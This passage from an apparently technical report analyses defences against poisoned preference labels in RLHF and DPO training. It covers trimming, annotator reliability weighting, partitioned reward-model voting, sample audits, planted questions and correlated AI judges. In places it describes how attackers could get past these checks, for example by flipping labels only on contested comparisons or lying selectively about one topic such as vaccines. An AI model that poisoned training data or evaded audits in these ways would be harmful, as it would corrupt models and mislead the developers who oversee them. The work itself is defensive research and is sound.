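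Trimming is the subject of Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They assume the same simple kind of model as in their attack paper, trained by DPO. In such a model, the developer can calculate how strongly flipping each label would pull on the weights without knowing which labels are false. The method discards the K comparisons with the strongest potential pull and trains on the rest. If L is the strongest pull any flip can have and N is the number of comparisons, their results imply that the average pull on the weights differs from that of clean, complete data by at most

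2LK/N + LK/(N − K).

The 2LK/N term accounts for what the developer loses by discarding data, and the LK/(N − K) term accounts for the false labels that remain. With two corrupt vendors out of sixty, the total is about 0.1L. With two out of six, it is about 1.17L, which is more than the average pull any dataset can exert, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Yang and colleagues also bound how far the weights move, but that bound involves dividing by a constant that they acknowledge can be very small, and it assumes that training never moves too far from its starting point.

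Trimming discards the comparisons between the most dissimilar responses, which may well be the most informative. Yang and colleagues also offer a version that gives these comparisons less weight instead of removing them. In their experiments, full trimming helped most when the false labels were concentrated on high-impact comparisons. Audits would reduce the amount of trimming needed, since a developer who trusts the audited groups only has to count and trim labels from the others.

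Reliability weighting uses the fact that the developer knows who supplied each label. In *Robust Preference Optimization* by Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), training alternates between estimating how reliable each annotator is and updating the language model, with less weight on labels that are probably wrong. If η is the annotator's estimated reliability and p is the model's current probability for the annotator's answer, the label's weight is

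pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities are already perfectly calibrated. The method raised win rates on a standard chatbot benchmark by up to 7%, so it seems useful against ordinary mistakes. It is much weaker against an attacker who lies selectively. If a vendor answers honestly on 95% of its comparisons and lies on the 5% that concern vaccines, its true reliability is 95%. On a vaccine question where the model is undecided, the vendor's lie therefore gets a weight of 95%. Even if the model gives the vendor's answer only a 10% chance, the lie still gets a weight of 68%.

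*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate chance of error for each comparison from features such as response length. This allows some topics or formats to be noisier than others. The guarantee holds only if the estimates are accurate, and an attacker has no reason to follow the pattern of honest mistakes. When the estimated chance of error exceeds 50%, training reverses the label, so a bad estimate could turn honest labels into false ones.

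### Making each model a voter

Partition and vote comes closest to restoring the sorting test. The developer divides the annotator groups into separate parts, trains one reward model on each, and has the models vote on which of two responses is better. Researchers have used this idea to certify classifiers. The version for annotator groups given here is this report's own derivation. Brief searches found no such certificate for preference data and no paper that applies the election-defence model to preference labels, but they were too limited to rule out either. The work they found on that model, such as *Protecting Elections by Recounting Ballots*, covers only elections.

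If each group belongs to only one part, k corrupt groups can affect at most k models. Each affected model can at worst switch its vote, which cuts the winner's lead by two. The order of the two responses is therefore safe if

the winner's lead in votes > 2k.

The guarantee holds however complicated the reward models are, and even if annotators never saw the two responses being compared. The developer has to fix each model's random numbers and starting point in advance, so that a model with no corrupt labels comes out the same whatever happens to the labels in the other parts. The starting point also has to be clean, because if someone has poisoned the example answers that every model learned from, the whole panel will have the same fault.

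The number of parts is a compromise between the accuracy of each model and the number of corrupt vendors the vote can withstand. With 60,000 comparisons from sixty equal vendors, a separate model for each vendor would learn from only 1,000 comparisons and might be too inaccurate to be useful. But if those models voted 42 to 18, the result would survive any eleven corrupt vendors without an audit. Ten models with six vendors each would learn from 6,000 comparisons per model. If they voted seven to three, two corrupt vendors in different parts could produce a tie. To prevent that, the developer would have to audit every vendor behind six of the seven winning models, which takes 36 audits.

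With more than two responses, each reward model can rank them all and award Borda points. The panel is then an election with one voter per model, so the sorting test applies exactly. Suppose an unpoisoned language model writes ten answers to a question, and the developer shows the user the one with the most points. If the test passes, corrupt annotators can't change which answer the user sees.

The guarantee doesn't extend to a language model that learns from the panel's scores. During reinforcement learning, the answers the language model writes at each step depend on the rewards it received earlier. If corrupt labels change how the panel ranks one close pair early on, the language model may later write answers it would not otherwise have written, and the developer's checks on the original answers don't cover those. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point about voting rules in general: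 a language model trained with a reward model that has good properties may still lack those properties.

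## What can auditing an annotator group actually establish?

Every guarantee so far assumes that auditing a group gives the developer its true labels. Most real checks cover only a sample, so at best they show that the group probably hasn't altered more than a certain share of its labels. That can be enough to protect a ranking if the checker can recognise an altered label, which is often the hardest part when the labels are preferences.

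### Relabelling a sample

The most direct audit is to have trusted staff judge a random sample of the group's comparisons again. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes checking by experts as the industry's usual form of quality control. Suppose someone has altered 5% of a group's labels, and the staff can recognise every altered label they see. The chance that a random sample of 60 contains none of them is about

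0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%.

A clean sample of 60 is therefore good evidence that the group altered less than 5% of its labels. It is much weaker evidence against smaller attacks. An attacker who altered 1% would escape detection about 55% of the time, and some of the backdoors described earlier needed only 0.5% to 3%.

The sample doesn't restore the labels that nobody checked, but it limits the damage they can do. Since one altered label shifts a plurality lead by at most two points, the developer can rerun the sorting test with each audited group's damage set to twice the number of altered labels that the audit might have missed, instead of zero. (This adjustment is a derivation, not a published result.)

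In the six-group example with relabelling, the developer audits G1 to G4 and leaves G5 and G6 open to attack. One of those two can cut A's lead over either rival by 140 points, and A's smaller lead is 250. A therefore stays first unless an audited group can cut that lead by another 110 points, which would take 55 altered labels out of 100. Checking four random labels in each audited group would be enough, since the chance of missing alteration on that scale is about 4%. Second place is much harder to protect, because B leads C by only 10 points.

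### Why a preference is harder to check than a ballot

Unlike a ballot, a preference label seldom has a trusted original to check it against, so the staff have to compare it with their own judgment, and honest people often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators judged each comparison. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of one dataset and 24% of the other, even after the researchers set aside cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. Most of the disagreements involved taste, such as how long an answer should be, or prompts that people could reasonably read in different ways. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24% of the disagreements analysed in the two datasets.

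This makes a sample of 60 far less informative. Suppose the staff would disagree with 25% of an honest group's labels. If an attacker flips 5% of the labels at random, disagreement rises only to 27.5%, which raises the expected mismatches in the sample from 15 to 16.5. The staff would have to check about 3,300 labels to tell these rates apart with a 5% chance of error either way, and the developer would need to know the honest group's disagreement rate in advance.

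A careful attacker could change a close ranking by flipping only the labels on comparisons where people split about evenly. The audit staff would agree with the false labels about as often as with the true ones, so an audit would reveal nothing unusual even with a very large sample.

The audit can also do harm by removing a minority view. G5 is the only one of the six groups that prefers B to A, so an auditor might find it suspicious and discard its labels. C would then overtake B by 105 to 70, as if an attacker had deleted the group. If the staff replaced G5's labels with their own instead, the ranking would partly reflect the staff's preferences. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic disagreement from random variation, but this doesn't identify an attacker, because an honest minority and a corrupt vendor can both disagree systematically.

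### Planted questions

Developers can also mix in questions whose answers they already know. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that in preference data these questions must have near-certain answers and look like ordinary questions. They used a reward model to find comparisons where one response was clearly better. In most of the six datasets they examined, human annotators had agreed with the model on more than 90% of the comparisons in the tenth where it was most confident.

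Liu and colleagues then tested these questions on 90 annotators recruited through Prolific, a crowd-work platform. The questions separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones better than obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". They recommend using a few tens to a hundred questions.

Adding questions to the test helps less than standard statistics would suggest, because annotators adjust their effort to it. If a company pays a bonus for passing, a more reliable test lets annotators do just enough work to be likely to pass. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks roughly as 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions. If annotators didn't adjust their effort, it would shrink exponentially.

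Planted questions catch carelessness better than they catch a targeted attack. Their answers must be nearly certain, so the questions leave out the contested comparisons, where an attacker can lie most freely. A vendor that lies only about vaccines will pass unless some of the questions concern vaccines. Someone who controls a whole vendor can also compare the questions that different workers receive and look for repeats. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers already flag repeated questions when the pool is small.

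### Agreement and consistency

Another check is to give annotators the same item twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In its example, 500 repeated items add $250 to a $5,000 job.

Repeating a question can expose an annotator who answers at random, but not one who lies consistently. Measuring agreement within a group can also miss an attack, because whoever controls a vendor can make all its labels agree. Agreement among honest annotators is often low. Zhang and colleagues report Cohen's kappas of 0.27 and 0.39 for their two datasets, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A vendor whose annotators agree almost perfectly on matters of taste may therefore deserve a closer look.

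Honest annotators also contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave to pairs of similar items. The scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of the pairs from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and in 36% of those from PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. One PRISM annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. This annotator seems to have had no settled preference, so it is hard to say what an audit would restore.

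Removing inconsistent annotators can change the result substantially. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing so in PluriHarms reversed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated a small labelling job by repeatedly drawing five annotators per prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. If the 18.6% combines both counts, removing inconsistent annotators changed fewer labels than that figure suggests. The figure also concerns harm ratings rather than preferences between responses, since the annotators in *PluriHarms* (2026), all based in the US, judged prompts.

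The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so filtering makes the labels stricter as well as less noisy. Part of this difference may come from the study's measure of inconsistency, which compares the spread of a person's ratings within a theme with the spread across random sets of prompts. Someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones on the same theme can therefore look inconsistent. The study found no clear divide between good and bad annotators, and leaves open whether filtering improves a reward model.

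### Bias from working conditions

Labels may also drift without anyone lying. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that people who work under sustained stress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional comfort. They propose an audit to look for this bias but have not measured it. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, which may not be typical of preference work.

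One of their illustrations shows why a small bias could matter. If stress affects 20% of the labels and makes the annotators who gave them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, the overall preference for it rises by three points. A rise from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the fitted reward difference. In the ideal case described in the first section, with β = 10, training would then make that response about 3.3 times as likely as its rival, if the two started out equally likely.

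Buying more labels produced under the same working conditions would not remove a bias caused by those conditions. Agreement checks could miss it, because annotators who share the conditions may share the bias. A developer could instead look for preferences that shift with hours worked or recent exposure to distressing prompts. This requires a record of when each annotator worked and what they saw, which public datasets usually lack.

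### Who is behind the account?

Provenance checks trace where labels came from and how they reached the developer. Payment records, logins and subcontracts can reveal that several accounts have the same owner, and signed copies of the labels can expose later tampering. These checks can't show that the account holder gave an honest opinion.

Identity checks at sign-up may not establish who does the work. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts by people buying and selling Amazon Mechanical Turk worker IDs. A genuine worker may also give the task to a language model. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that this threatens the promise of fully human responses that recruitment platforms depend on.

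For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed answers from language models. Their most common clues were writing style and unusually fast work. A preference label is often a single click, so a developer would have no writing style to examine. However, Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports an analysis that found little sign of chatbots in online survey data so far, though two of the analysis's authors work for Prolific.

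### How many groups could fail?

No audit directly reveals k, the number of groups that an attacker can corrupt, but a developer can get some evidence about k by auditing vendors at random. As calculated earlier, 27 random audits have a 95% chance of including at least one of five corrupt vendors out of sixty. If all 27 find no corruption, there are probably fewer than five corrupt vendors. This inference holds only if the audits are perfect, and it doesn't rule out an attack next month.

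Past failure rates can be misleading, because groups may not fail independently. Suppose each of sixty vendors has a 5% chance of being corrupt. If they are corrupted independently, there is a 97% chance that at most six are corrupt, so k = 6 looks reasonable. If all sixty use the same labelling software and the 5% is the chance that someone has compromised it, then either none are corrupt or all are. The expected number of corrupt vendors is three in both cases, but in the second case k = 6 gives no protection if the software is compromised.

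An attacker may also be able to create more groups. Suppose a corrupt vendor with 100 labels splits into five companies with 20 labels each. The attacker still controls 100 labels, but a plan for k = 2 now covers only 40 of them. The developer could avoid this by assuming a limit on the share of labels that an attacker controls, rather than on the number of groups, because splitting a company doesn't change the total share. But checking an audit plan then becomes the knapsack problem described earlier, where each group's weight is its number of labels.

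Audits also differ in cost and reliability. Sixty checks may be enough for a group that answers factual questions, while a group that judges literary style could need thousands. The integer program can handle different fees, but the developer has to compare audits that offer the same assurance. Otherwise the program will favour a cheap audit that establishes very little.

### When the annotators are AI models

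Vendors that all get their labels from one AI model are in effect a single group. The same could be true of vendors that use human annotators if those annotators paste comparisons into the same chatbot, and the developer might never know.

Using different models helps, but less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. Researchers measure this through the average correlation ρ between the errors of n AI judges. The judges then provide about as much information as

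n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. They were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining their votes made up at most 11% of the shortfall in accuracy.

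Stronger models can share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on preference comparisons. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check labels for online shopping, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

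These studies measure ordinary mistakes, so a developer can't use 1.4 as the number of groups in the sorting test. None of the studies tried to fool several models with the same input, as an attacker would need to, though shared mistakes make such an attack more plausible. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors that judges have in common.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of AI judges gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of safety examples, even within the same model family. Conflicting labels from two AI vendors are therefore weak evidence that someone tampered with either vendor.

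### Auditing items instead of groups

A developer could also judge items rather than groups. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies how to find the best items in a large collection when many raters may be lying. Each rater scores a random selection of items, and a trusted manager scores a few. At least a fraction α of the raters are reliable, while the others can collude and give any scores they like.

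The reliable raters roughly agree on which items are best, so they form a large cluster. At most 1/α separate clusters of that size can exist, and the algorithm uses the manager's scores to choose which one to trust. Two raters will seldom have scored the same items, so the algorithm first estimates the missing scores by looking for a simple pattern that fits the whole table.

The number of items the manager must score doesn't grow with the size of the collection, and the method works even if most raters are dishonest. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the manager needs 1/(βε²) scores and each rater needs 1/(βα³ε⁴), where α is the share of raters who are reliable, β is the share of items to select, and ε is the acceptable loss in their average quality. To select the top 10% with a loss of 0.1 when half the raters are reliable, these formulas give 1,000 scores from the manager but 800,000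 from each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues say the raters' requirement is probably higher than necessary. For now, the result is more useful as evidence that a little trusted judgment can help a lot than as a practical method.

The method requires no limit on k, but it is also vulnerable to fake accounts. If an attacker adds enough of them to halve α, each rater has to do eight times as much work. The method also assumes that reliable raters make independent errors and broadly share the manager's ranking, so it treats an honest minority with different tastes as unreliable. It returns a set of good items without ordering them, so it could help a developer choose training examples but wouldn't certify a complete ranking.

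### Making lies less useful

Some attackers are annotators who want the trained model to reflect their own preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask whether a training method can remove the incentive to misreport. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can get an outcome they prefer by lying. Existing methods are not strategyproof, and in the worst case a single annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about.

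With ten labellers, any fully strategyproof method can produce a result that is worth only a tenth as much to them on average as the best one available. The proof uses a classic theorem from voting theory that a rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can ignore what most people want.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise method that fits a separate reward model to each labeller and takes the median of each weight, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty. If five vendors honestly give response length weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean and the median are both 3. If the last vendor exaggerates and reports 100, the mean rises to 22 but the median stays at 3. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under extra assumptions about the data and the available policies, the most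 a labeller can gain by lying shrinks as each labeller supplies more comparisons. The result also approaches the best possible one as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow.

The median offers some protection against an outside attacker too. If someone takes over the vendors with weights of 1 and 2 and reports 100 for both, the median rises only to 5, within the range of the honest vendors, while the mean rises to about 42. But moving a weight from 3 to 5 could still reverse the ranking of two close responses. An attacker who controls three of the five vendors can set the median to any value.
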